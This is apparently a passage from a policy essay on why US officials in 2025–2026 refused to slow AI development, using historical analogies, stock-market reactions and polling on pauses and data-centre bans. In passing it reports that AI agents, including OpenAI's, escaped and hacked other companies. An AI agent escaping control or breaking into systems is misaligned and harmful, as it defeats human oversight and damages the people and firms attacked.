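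Block's account of depressions suggests that a crash would make a pause easier, because there would be less investment left to lose. Leicht expects a crash to make policies aimed at catastrophic risk harder to pass. Those policies rest on the belief that AI will soon become very powerful, and a crash would discredit both the people who warned about this and the people who promoted it. Leicht expects populist measures against the industry to become more attractive instead. In the inequality, a crash lowers *L*, but it also lowers the leader's estimates of *p* and *D*.

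Leicht wrote soon after the release of GPT-5, when the case for catastrophic risk relied heavily on forecasts. By late 2026 its supporters could point to actual escapes and break-ins by AI agents, which a fall in share prices would not refute. A crash would therefore probably damage their credibility less now than he feared.

### British finance before and after 2008

Before the financial crisis, Britain relied on its banks about as heavily as any government now relies on AI. Financial companies paid roughly a quarter of corporation tax. One industry estimate, which included their employees' income tax, put their share of all tax at nearly 14%. The banks' assets were worth more than four times the country's GDP. In June 2007 Gordon Brown, then chancellor, told financiers that a "new golden age" was beginning for the City of London.

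Dependence seems to have weakened bank supervision. The Financial Services Authority, which had supervised the Royal Bank of Scotland, described in its 2011 report on the bank's failure sustained political pressure to keep its approach "light touch" and to protect London's competitive position. This is close to an official admission of the mechanism Block described, although a regulator explaining its own failure had a reason to blame politicians. The case is an imperfect test because few officials believed the banks were dangerous, and we don't know whether they would have accepted slower growth if they had.

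The banks then collapsed, and the government bought about £66 billion of shares in RBS and Lloyds. Its total support, mostly guarantees, peaked at more than £1 trillion. Output fell by about 6%, and annual borrowing rose to about 10% of GDP.

After the 2008 financial crisis, the British government moved quickly to restrain the banks, taxing bankers' bonuses in 2009 and introducing a levy on banks in 2011. A commission under the economist John Vickers recommended that large banks separate their everyday banking from their riskier business. It estimated that its reforms would cost the economy £1 billion to £3 billion a year, while financial crises cost an average of around £40 billion a year, so the reforms had to prevent only a small part of that damage to be worthwhile. Much the same calculation would have favoured reform before 2008, but no government had acted on it.

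The banks had lost much of their power to block new rules because they needed public money and were no longer producing the tax revenue that had protected them. Parliament also gave them a long time to adjust, passing the separation rules in 2013 to take effect in 2019.

As Block would have predicted, the banks regained some influence as the economy recovered. In 2015, while HSBC was considering moving its headquarters abroad, the government announced a gradual cut in the levy, though it also added an 8% surcharge on bank profits. It reduced the surcharge to 3% in 2023 and abolished the cap on bankers' bonuses the same year. The separation rules remain, but a higher threshold exempts more banks.

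An AI accident on the scale of the 2008 financial crisis might likewise make a pause possible. But Britain could regulate its banks afterwards because it survived the crisis and could repair the damage. People who fear losing control of AI doubt that they would get a second chance. The banks could also keep lending under the new rules, whereas a training limit would stop frontier developers from building their next product.

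### Climate policy in fossil-fuel economies

Climate policy has the same structure as the inequality, since each country bears the cost of its own restraint but shares the benefit with everyone else. In 2007 Ecuador offered not to extract the oil under part of Yasuní National Park if other countries paid it $3.6 billion, about half the oil's value. By 2013 it had received only about $13 million, and the president cancelled the plan.

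Ten years later Ecuadorians voted to stop the drilling anyway, by 59% to 41%. The field produced about 12% of the country's oil, and the state oil company put the loss at $13.8 billion over two decades, or roughly 0.6% of GDP a year. Voters in a fairly poor country knowingly gave up income their government relied on, though many probably cared more about the forest and its inhabitants than about the climate. The government was much less willing. It was supposed to shut the field within a year, but by the deadline it had barely begun to close the wells.

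Australia's carbon price is a warning about compensating households for a policy's costs. In July 2012 Australia, one of the world's largest coal exporters, began charging big polluters A$23 per tonne of carbon dioxide under Julia Gillard's government. The Treasury expected this to cost the average household A$9.90 a week, and the government gave households an average of A$10.10 a week in tax cuts and benefits. The investment collapse that opponents had predicted did not happen. Mining investment peaked in the policy's first year, although most of it went to projects that companies had begun earlier.

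The government still lost the 2013 election to Tony Abbott, who had promised to "axe the tax", and Parliament repealed the carbon tax in 2014. Labor had also changed leaders twice and broken a promise not to introduce one, so the policy was only one cause of the defeat. But Australia shows that a government can solve the economic problem in the way Przeworski and Wallerstein describe and still fail to persuade voters, who in this case noticed their electricity bills more than their tax cuts.

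Denmark found restraint easier. In 2020, when it was the European Union's largest oil producer, it stopped offering new licences and decided to end production by 2050. The government expected to lose about 13 billion kroner, or around half a percent of one year's GDP, and output had already been falling for more than 15 years. Like the British bank reforms, the decision gave companies time to adjust, in this case three decades. A country with a growing AI industry would have much more to give up, and a pause phased in over decades would be useless.

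AI also differs from fossil fuels in how many countries must act. No single oil producer can do much about the climate, because others can supply the same customers. Only a few companies, mostly American, train the most capable AI models, so the United States could reduce the danger substantially by itself, at least until others caught up. Its *p* would be far larger than Ecuador's. But a country that gives up coal can buy wind turbines and solar panels instead. Nothing similar could replace the frontier models that a pause prevented, although existing models would still do most of the work they do today.

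### The business closures of 2020

In spring 2020 governments closed much of their economies to slow the spread of COVID-19. In the United States, output fell by about 8% in the second quarter, employers cut around 22 million jobs in two months, and unemployment reached 14.8%. The S&P 500 had already fallen by a third. British output fell by about a fifth in the second quarter. These losses were several times larger than most estimates of the economic damage from an AI pause.

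The closures refute the strong version of the dependence argument as a general rule. Governments of the left and right accepted enormous and immediate losses once they thought the danger was great enough, even though their countries relied on the businesses they were closing. In the United States, where it was an election year, Donald Trump warned in March that the cure must not be worse than the problem, and hoped to reopen the country by Easter. A week later, after his advisers showed him projections of mass deaths, he extended his distancing guidelines to the end of April. Governors issued most of the binding orders, and those of both parties closed businesses.

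Part of the loss would have happened without any orders. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used mobile-phone data to compare neighbouring areas with different rules. Visits to businesses fell by 60%, but legal restrictions explained only 7 percentage points of that. Frightened customers chose to stay at home. If a government paused AI after a serious accident, customers and investors might likewise have pulled back already, in which case the order itself would cost relatively little.

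Governments also replaced much of the lost income. In March 2020, Congress passed a relief package of about $2 trillion, and Americans' total disposable income rose that year even as output fell. Britain's furlough scheme paid wages for 11.7 million jobs over its lifetime and cost about £70 billion. These payments weakened the punishment Lindblom described, because people who could not work still received money. A similar scheme for data-centre builders and chip workers would be far smaller, but the United States would have to borrow for it at much higher interest rates than in 2020. Its debt is also larger, at about 100% of GDP compared with 79% before the pandemic.

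The pandemic also gave leaders much better evidence than they are likely to have about AI. They could see full hospitals in Italy and count the dead at home. A city that closed its bars protected its own residents within weeks, so *s* and *c* were both high, and it didn't need a treaty to benefit. With AI, leaders may have to act on experts' disputed forecasts, and the benefit depends partly on what China does.

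Even with these advantages, support for the closures did not last long. Most American states began to reopen within about two months, well before a vaccine was available, as business owners protested and unemployment rose. A pause on training would cost much less each month, but safety researchers might need it to last for years.

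## The reasons officials gave for refusing to slow AI, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 and 2026, American officials gave four main reasons for refusing to slow AI: economic growth, competition with China, disbelief in the danger, and distrust of the companies asking for a slowdown. The same official sometimes gave different reasons in different months, so recent events and the audience matter when interpreting each statement.

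### Recession without a bailout

On 24 November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited a Wall Street Journal report that AI investment had accounted for about half of American economic growth in the first half of the year. According to Asianet Newsable, he wrote that a reversal would risk a recession and added, "We can't afford to go backwards." Sacks was commenting on the report rather than responding to a proposal to slow AI, although the administration was trying to override state AI laws at the time.

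Some readers thought Sacks was preparing the public for a bailout. If the economy cannot withstand a fall in AI investment, the government might have to pay to prevent one. The next day Sacks said he was puzzled by this reading, because he had already opposed a bailout and did not think the industry needed one. Earlier that month he had argued that if one frontier developer failed, others would take its place.

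Sacks could hold both views if he thought the government should avoid causing a fall in AI investment but should not pay to stop one. Still, a recession started by nervous investors would hurt as much as one started by a regulator, so his denial suggests a limit to what he would give up to keep investment from falling.

By May 2026, Sacks had added a claim about voters. In the same post that compared stopping AI to halting the economy, he wrote, "Polls may show that AI is not popular, but economic growth is." This is close to Fred Block's theory that officials protect investment because a slump would cost them public support. Bove also cites a Wall Street Journal account of a meeting Sacks had with technology leaders and lawmakers near the end of his time in the job. At that meeting, he attacked efforts to slow AI for "all the damage that would do to our economic growth".

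### The companies ask for a slowdown

On 9 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Jerusalem Post's *'China, Democrats hoax'*. Three days later Dario Amodei published his essay calling on the industry to pace frontier development. He wanted governments to let competitors coordinate on safety without breaking antitrust law, agree on safety standards with other democracies, and negotiate with China.

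Amodei's rivals backed him. Sam Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitments, and wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported him, and that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated agreement. But Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to all of these companies, called the risks overblown.

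The split makes it harder to attribute the government's refusal to lobbying alone, because several of the companies with the most to lose were asking for restraint. They had asked for pacing rather than a pause, so the government was turning down something much milder than the halts that economists and investors have tried to model. Amodei's requests would have cost the government very little money, and the cost to the economy would have depended on how far the companies slowed down.

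### Trump's refusal

President Trump dismissed fears of extinction on 10 September, before Amodei's essay appeared. On 13 September, he told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins with AI wins". He said guardrails were possible but complained of "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*).

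The next day, in a series of much angrier posts, Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and said that only China was happy about the campaign against AI and data centres. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy" (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026).

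Trump made his clearest statement about growth in a phone call that day to Huang, who was on stage at a conference run by the podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Trump said data centres make people and states wealthy, and called them "the oil of the next 20 to 25 years". He also said "we have to be a little bit careful", but that being prudent did not mean stopping an industry.

The comparison with oil overstates how much data centres benefit a state. An oil state earns money from a scarce resource under its own land, while an American state often has to offer tax breaks to attract a data centre. Trump was also partly arguing against something Amodei had not proposed, since pacing would not restrict where companies may build. But Trump treated people who fear AI and people who object to a data centre in their neighbourhood as the same opponents, so he could answer both by defending construction.

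On 13 September Sacks, by then an outside adviser, called Amodei's proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies wanted rules that would hold back newer rivals. He suspected that they also feared lawsuits if their models helped someone carry out a damaging cyberattack. He said he would support the companies in slowing down if they found their unreleased models frightening, but told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

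This is hard to reconcile with what he wrote in May. If stopping progress in AI would halt the economy, several leading companies slowing down together should have alarmed him whether or not a law required it. Perhaps he thought pacing was too mild to do much harm. Or he may have expected the companies not to act on the offer because of competition, which was why they had asked for help.

Trump and Sacks both opposed slowing AI, but they also disagreed about how regulation would affect the companies that wanted it. Trump thought it would ruin them, and Sacks thought it would protect them, though they may have been imagining different rules.

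### What share prices showed on 14 September

Zheng (2026), in *“AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元*, reports that Nvidia fell 3.4% and lost about $177 billion in value on Monday 14 September, investors' first chance to react to Amodei's essay. ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print advanced chips, fell 7.3%, and two smaller European suppliers lost more than 11%. The Nasdaq, an index with many technology companies, closed 0.6% lower. It had probably fallen further earlier in the day, since CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) put the drop at 1%.

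A share price already reflects what investors expected yesterday, so a one-day move measures only what changed. Economists who study such moves usually subtract the change in the wider market and attribute the rest to the news. Here, that leaves a fall of about 2.8% for Nvidia. A simple way to interpret it is:

*Fall in price = increase in the probability of a slowdown × loss if the slowdown happens*

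If a slowdown would reduce Nvidia's value by 56%, the figure for chipmakers in the private investor's model of a two-year halt, a 2.8% fall means that investors thought a slowdown had become 5 percentage points more likely. If a milder slowdown would reduce it by only 20%, the same fall means an increase of 14 points. The price is consistent with both, so it can't show how expensive investors thought a slowdown would be.

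Even the 2.8% is uncertain. Nvidia usually moves more than the Nasdaq, so some of the gap may have been ordinary. Trump had also rejected the idea the day before the market opened, which presumably made the fall smaller than if he had welcomed it.

Nvidia had already lost about 5% in the four trading days before 14 September. Coxon's warning may explain part of that fall, but investors were also worried about inflation, the Iran war and rising interest rates. On 27 August, after forecasting strong sales, Nvidia had gained $442 billion in market value, two and a half times what it lost on 14 September.

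Prices seem to have recovered quickly. By 18 September Nvidia was up 18% for the year, according to ABC News' *How important is AI to the stock market?* (2026). The company was worth about $4.5 trillion at the start of the year, so this would put it at roughly $5.3 trillion, slightly more than before the fall. Trump's refusal may have helped, but other events that week may have too. The larger falls in October and November had different causes.

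The fall in Nvidia's share price had a tiny direct effect on the economy. Even if American households had owned all of Nvidia and cut their spending by 2 to 2.7 cents for each dollar they lost, they would have spent $3.5 billion to $4.8 billion less, or about 0.01% of GDP. Trump had refused before trading began, so the fall can't have caused his refusal. He may have refused partly because he feared such a fall, but we can't tell that from the share prices.

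### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump hosted AI executives at the White House and signed "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.

Under the voluntary accord, the companies agreed to set up internal safety controls, have an independent auditor check whether the controls work, and have a committee of each board review the results. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that about ten people would watch over it. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

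The accord resembles the least demanding part of Amodei's proposal, because outside auditors can examine a company's safety controls while the company trains its next model as fast as before. Amodei signed the accord but told reporters that the risks were very real and that how to address them was "still under discussion".

Trump emphasised growth when he and AI executives signed a voluntary safety pact, praising them for a technology that would produce "unbelievable growth". The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that he also supported building data centres quickly despite local concerns. But an official who cared only about staying ahead of China would have liked the same pact, because it promised some safety without slowing AI development.

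*Trump, Big AI go all-in together* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as part of a shared bet in which Trump and the companies will find it hard to disown a failure. This gives Trump more reason to deny problems while they are small. But he would also be partly responsible for a large accident, and he might want to show that he had stopped it from happening again.

### Bessent on responsibility and risk

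Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took the danger more seriously than Trump did, at least the danger to the financial system. Mueller (2026) reports in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* that he took up the subject partly because banks feared in June that advanced models could cause an outage that left them unable to send money.

In September, however, Bessent suspected the companies of wanting government oversight so that they could share the blame with the government. He told them, "We cannot absolve you of responsibility" (Pringle, *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*, 2026). In early October he complained about people in AI who raised the alarm without offering solutions, which was a little unfair to Amodei, who had proposed several. When an interviewer asked about executives who wanted regulation, Bessent said they should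 slow down, then (Sina Finance, *贝森特批评AI风险警告是危言耸听*, 2026). He wanted AI development to speed up safely.

Like Sacks, Bessent was inviting the companies to slow down voluntarily, though the government would not require it. Officials would be unlikely to suggest a slowdown, even sarcastically, if they believed it would wreck the economy.

On 21 October, during a worldwide fall in technology shares, US Treasury Secretary Bessent told investors at a closed event in New York that he saw no "systemic" risk from the AI boom (Ruberry, 2026, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears*, citing the Financial Times). According to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, he argued that some of the world's cleverest people had put nearly all their wealth into AI companies. Their investments are weak evidence for his view, since founders usually have most of their wealth in their own companies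 and many have lost it.

Bessent's view is logically compatible with the claim that a pause would be unaffordable, because he was saying that a collapse was unlikely, not that the country could easily survive one. But he was also denying the worst forecasts' assumption that trouble in AI was about to spread through the financial system.

### Hassett's answer after the midterms

On 6 November, a day after the big fall in AI shares, Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, told reporters that the economy could still thrive if data-centre building slowed. According to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI丨美白宮顧問:即使數據中心建設放緩 經濟仍能蓬勃發展*, he said that growth did not depend entirely on data centres and that the country did not need every planned one. He expected GDP to grow by about 4% if nothing unforeseen went wrong.

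This is the strongest official statement against the claim that the United States cannot afford to slow AI. It comes from the president's chief economic adviser and concerns construction, the part of the boom that adds most directly to American jobs. It also fits the simulation Furman published three days later better than Sacks's version does.

Hassett had reasons to play down the danger, though, because investors were nervous and voters in many places had just chosen to restrict data centres. EconoTimes' *Hassett Says Trump Respects Communities Opposing Data Center Projects* (2026) reports that he expected the votes to leave near-term construction on schedule, with later projects going to states whose governors wanted them. He also estimated that AI investment would total $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, or about $1.3 trillion a year, roughly double what Apollo expected the hyperscalers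 to spend in 2026. His optimism about the economy therefore came from a forecast that included an AI boom.

He was still reassuring investors on 29 November, when he contrasted AI companies' large earnings with the losses of the dot-com years. Cailianshe's *白宫高官再为AI行情“撑腰”* (2026) reports his remarks alongside Anthropic's stock-market filing, which shows an operating loss of about $1.3 billion for the first nine months of 2026, despite $6.6 billion in cash from operations.

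Sacks stressed how much the economy needed AI because he wanted to discourage people from restraining it, while Hassett was trying to calm people who feared that restraint was coming and stressed how well the economy could do with less AI. Neither statement is a good measure of how much the economy depends on AI, but together they show that the administration had no settled position on the question.

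Also in November, Amodei proposed laws that would let the government block risky training runs and make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in December that Sacks had again called this regulatory capture. As in September, he objected to Amodei's motives, not to lost economic growth.

### Britain, the European Union and China

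British leaders have been more willing to acknowledge the danger. In November, Burnham could call for international agreement on human control of AI at little economic cost, because Britain trains few frontier models.

In Brussels, the argument about a pause has mostly been about whether to pause AI regulation. In July 2025, dozens of European companies, including ASML and Airbus, asked the European Commission to suspend parts of the AI Act for two years. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause, but four months later the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules. This suggests that an official refusal can give way quickly under pressure. Here the pressure was against regulation, but a frightened public could push for it.

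Chinese leaders have spoken of balancing development against security. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang said the world urgently needed more agreement on where that balance lay, and proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI. This was not an offer to slow down. But Li did not describe the danger as a hoax, so Beijing has not made Trump's main objection to a slowdown in public.

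In October 2026 Bessent said the United States would propose an emergency system for notifying China of AI incidents and being notified in return (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). The system would not slow growth in either country. It would modestly begin the communication needed for a joint slowdown, and the proposal suggests that some American officials think both countries could face the same accident.

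### Comparing growth with the other reasons

The table sorts the main American statements against slowing AI by the reasons each official gave.

| Date | Official | Growth | China | Danger exaggerated | Distrust of companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Sacks | Reversal risks recession | | | |
| May 2026 | Sacks | Stopping AI would halt the economy | | | |
| 13 September 2026 | Sacks | | | | Regulatory capture |
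| 13–14 September 2026 | Trump | Data centres are like oil | "Whoever wins with AI wins" | "Hoax" | Doubts the executives' business sense |
| September–October 2026 | Bessent | Wants safe acceleration | | Alarmism without solutions | Labs want to avoid responsibility |
| November 2026 | Sacks | | | | Regulatory capture |

Growth was Sacks's main argument while nobody in the industry was asking for a slowdown. When Amodei made a specific proposal, Sacks switched to discussing the companies' motives, and Trump talked mostly about China and the hoax. Trump still cited growth, especially when he defended data centres, but he gave other reasons first and more often.

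Trump's disbelief that AI will cause a disaster is almost enough to explain his refusal to slow it. A leader who thinks the probability of disaster is close to zero will refuse a slowdown even if its economic cost is very small, because he sees no benefit in it. His refusal therefore doesn't show that he thought the cost was large.

The administration does take some dangers seriously, however. In June 2026 it banned two of Anthropic's most advanced models for about two weeks because it feared that people could bypass the models' safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. It used export-control law because it had no law written for AI safety. Although the ban did not pause training and mainly hurt one company, it interrupted a leading developer's sales, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that growth always comes first.

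When asked directly about a pause, officials cited rivalry with China more than economic growth. In May 2025 the columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans could end up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. He did not mention growth, and his answer left open the possibility of a pause that China joined.

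But the administration has not always put the race with China first. It agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China for a share of the revenue, although those chips help Chinese companies train better models. A government that considered the race decisive would probably give up a few billion dollars to win it, though officials can argue that the sales keep China reliant on American technology. Amodei and Altman had also asked for international coordination, a natural way to address Vance's worry, but Trump did not act on their request.

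Of the four reasons, distrust of the companies is the least convincing explanation for the policy. If executives are exaggerating the danger for profit, it makes sense to reject the rules they ask for, but much less sense to let them police themselves, as the accord does.

Growth therefore seems to have been a secondary reason for refusing to slow AI in September 2026. It better explains why the administration promotes data centres than why it rejected pacing. The evidence is weaker than the number of quotations suggests, because most come from three men, one of whom had left his White House post by March.

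### Reasons that officials may not give

The table may understate the importance of growth, because an official who cared mainly about growth might have talked about China instead. Saying "we must beat China" appeals to voters of both parties and makes critics sound unpatriotic. An official who says "we need the growth" is more likely to be asked how much growth would justify how much danger.

The desire for growth could also make officials less willing to believe the warnings about AI. In a 2014 study, the psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay told some people that the remedy for climate change was government regulation and told others that it was the free market. About 22% of Republicans in the first group accepted a scientific statement about warming, compared with 55% in the second group, though the statement was the same. Trump, who compared the warnings about AI to those about climate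 change, might likewise find the danger easier to believe if the remedy did not threaten a boom he is proud of. The study can't show that this happened, but it suggests that disbelief and growth are harder to separate as reasons than they look in a table.

Personal motives may also matter. Sacks is a technology investor. In *I am the Hoax Buster*, Basu (2026) argues that Trump sees the AI boom as his own and the safety campaign as an attempt to deny him his place in history. Basu lists other attractions for Trump, including the race with China, a booming stock market, huge construction projects and powerful executives competing for his attention. If Basu is right, Trump values growth partly as proof of his success, and a pause could offend him even if it cost the economy very little.

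Two partly private remarks have also become public. Sacks made the growth argument to lawmakers and technology leaders behind closed doors, which suggests that he did not reserve it for the public. Bessent told a room of investors that he saw no systemic problem, and his spokesman said Bessent had already said all of it in public. However, both men were speaking to people they wanted to persuade or reassure, many of whom had money in AI.

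## Voters, data-centre bans and the politics of growth

Sacks conceded in May 2026 that AI was unpopular but assumed that voters would still want the growth it brought. If he was right, a government that slowed AI would lose votes even among people who dislike the technology. Pollsters have asked Americans about this in several ways, and since 2025 many towns and some states have had to decide whether to turn down data centres and the money they bring.

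### What Americans tell pollsters

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from late September, 64% held this view, including 54% of Republicans, and only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Opinion had hardly changed since February, when Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* put the share at 63%, even though OpenAI's agents had escaped and hacked other companies in the meantime.

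In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults released on 30 September, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Only 34% expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives, and 53% expected more harm. When given four options for American AI companies, 30% said the companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% said they should slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, based on a poll from the same month, also concluded that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

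Support for a pause is higher when pollsters ask about it directly. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a summer 2025 survey of 1,509 adults, in which 67% supported and 16% opposed a temporary halt, until regulation is stronger, to work on AI that can beat humans at most tasks. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for such measures, found just under two thirds in favour of an immediate pause until developers prove that AI is safe.

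### Questions that name a price

Neither question mentioned a cost, so people could support a pause while assuming it would not affect their jobs or savings. In a real debate, opponents would tell them otherwise. Support for climate policy shows how much cost can matter. In a 2018 AP-NORC poll, 57% of Americans said they would pay an extra $1 a month on their electricity bill to fight climate change, but only 23% would pay $40.

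A leader also needs to know how many people would change their vote over a pause. Suppose 67% of voters support a pause and 16% oppose it, as in the Verasight poll, but only 2% of supporters would switch parties over it, compared with 15% of opponents. A leader who paused would gain 1.3% of the electorate and lose 2.4%, despite doing what most voters wanted.

A few pollsters have included a trade-off in their questions, among them Quinnipiac, Harris (Axios, 2025, *Americans to business*), Fox News (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*) and Change Research (Swartz, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*).

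| Survey | Date and sample | Price of caution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | May 2025, Americans | Delayed breakthroughs | 77% want companies to develop AI slowly |
| Balara | December 2025, registered voters | Less chance of staying ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 prefer a careful approach |
| Swartz | April 2026, 2,702 registered voters | China may take the lead | A majority prefer stricter rules |
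| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026, US adults | Slower AI development | 86% support independent safety standards, 9% oppose |

Slower development would hardly bother the 77% of Quinnipiac's respondents who wanted companies to slow down or stop. The prospect of a Chinese lead is a better test of support for stricter rules, because many Americans would mind it. In a June 2026 Pew survey, 43% considered American leadership in AI extremely or very important, according to EMARKETER's *Americans doubt US AI leadership as China gains an edge in perception*. Swartz found in 2025 that most voters wanted to keep America's lead, but that most still preferred stricter rules when they had to choose.

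Arguments about China change some minds. In an older survey by America's New Majority Project, the share who wanted AI developed as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, to 33%, after people considered the threat of China becoming the world leader, though half still wanted limits. If a campaign reduced support for a pause by the same amount, Verasight's 67% would fall to 53%, a much narrower majority.

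None of these pollsters asked people whether they would give up money. A two-year delay in profits is estimated to cost 0.3% of GDP, or about $700 per American household if spread evenly. A loss of 1% would be about $2,300 per household. A useful poll would include such sums in the question, along with the chance of losing a job or part of a pension.

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of imaginary AI policies in December 2025 and asked which they preferred. The policies varied at random in whether they favoured safety or innovation, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Because these features varied independently, the researchers could isolate the effect of each. People chose policies that favoured safety roughly 56% of the time and policies that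 favoured innovation roughly 44% of the time, a difference of 12 percentage points.

If the researchers had also given each policy a price, they could have calculated how much people would pay for safety:

*Acceptable cost = $100 × effect of safety ÷ support lost per $100*

Suppose every $100 a year in cost per household lowered support by 2 points. The preference for safety would then be worth $600 a year, slightly less than the total cost of the cheaper pause and about a quarter of that of the more expensive one. The 2-point figure is invented, and favouring safety is a much vaguer policy than a pause, but the example shows how a large majority can disappear at a cost economists consider realistic.

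The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, while in China it was too weak to rule out chance. The survey did not cover Taiwan or South Korea, which would probably lose the most from a halt in chip orders. Respondents with high incomes, degrees and professional jobs cared less about safety relative to innovation than others did. Most senior officials belong to this group, so they may underestimate how much caution the public would accept.

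### Turning down data centres

Votes on data centres are better evidence than polls in one respect, because the people voting may lose the investment. Local moratoriums are hard to count, since towns adopt them separately and often let them expire, but they are clearly becoming more common. In August 2025 St. Charles, Missouri, banned new data centres for a year after residents objected to a 440-acre project near the wells that supply their drinking water. Data Center Watch counted $98 billion of projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed between late March and June of that year. In early 2026 legislators in more than ten states proposed statewide moratoriums.

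In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex the site of a proposed data-centre complex, although supporters expected the project to bring 180 permanent jobs and about $250 million in taxes for the city, county and state over ten years. The developer, Beale Infrastructure, planned to build the complex, known as Project Blue and worth about $3.6 billion, on land outside the city. It wanted annexation so that the site could use the city's water, but residents of the desert city objected. After the vote, Beale redesigned the complex to cool its computers with air and continued without the city. State regulators approved its electricity supply in December. The county and state could still collect taxes from the project, but Tucson had given up its share.

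State governments have been more divided. In April 2026 Maine's legislature passed a moratorium on large data centres. Governor Janet Mills said she accepted the general idea, but she vetoed the moratorium because it made no exception for a project in Jay, a town that had lost its paper mill. She was protecting local growth. New York's governor imposed a moratorium three months later, and in November Maine elected Hannah Pingree, who had also called for a pause on construction.

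### Sanders and Shapiro

Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on data-centre construction in December 2025, three months before he introduced his bill. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, a Republican, asked for more limits on construction the same month. Sacks replied in January, warning that such pessimism could make the country lose the AI race, but he did not mention a recession (Bove, 2026, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*).

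In September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI, and punish violators with up to 20 years in prison, according to *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026). Unlike the data-centre bill, their proposal would restrict training itself. House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected an emergency moratorium but said he would recall the House to vote on AI rules "if we had the solution". He argued that Congress did not yet understand the problem well enough.

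Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat who may run for president in 2028, boasted in 2025 that Amazon's plan to spend $20 billion on AI infrastructure was the largest private investment in the state's history. But in August 2026, with his Republican opponent campaigning to halt data centres, he attacked "predatory developers" and signed an executive order with strict new conditions. The order covered electricity costs, jobs, transparency and the environment, and gave towns more say, Axios reported.

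Shapiro did not ban data centres, so Pennsylvania could keep much of the investment, but he evidently decided that praising it was no longer enough to win votes. In Wisconsin, the Republican candidate for governor, a close ally of Trump, attacked his opponent in advertisements for suggesting that the state could become a global centre for AI data. Candidates usually attack what they think voters dislike, so both campaigns are evidence that politicians no longer expected data-centre growth to be popular.

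### The elections of November 2026

On 3 November voters decided dozens of local questions about data centres. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (2026) covers 42 questions in 39 places across eight states, 32 of them binding. The side that wanted to restrict or reject data centres won every one, with between 60% and 88% of the vote and a median of 77%. Williams (2026), in *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures*, covers ten states and reports one exception. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg headline about the one town that voted in favour. The results differ because the lists include different measures.

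Republican areas voted much like Democratic ones. Of the 38 places whose 2024 presidential vote the researchers could identify, 29 had voted for Trump. Support for restrictions was 80% in Trenton, Ohio, where Trump won 77% of the two-party vote, and 82% in Granville, Ohio, where Kamala Harris won 65%.

These places are not a random sample, because a question usually reaches the ballot where opponents have already organised. National polls suggest that this selection explains only part of the result. In early June, YouGov (2026) found that 60% of Americans would oppose a data centre in their community and 24% would support one. Among those with an opinion, 71% were opposed, which is not far below the median on election day.

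Opinion seems to have turned against data centres quickly. *What AI Speaks for Your Community* (2025) cites a Heatmap poll in which supporters of data centres led opponents by about 2 points, whereas in the YouGov poll they trailed by 36. Different wording may account for some of the gap. But by summer 2026, voters in an Echelon Insights poll rated a local data centre below every other project in the survey, including a nuclear power plant.

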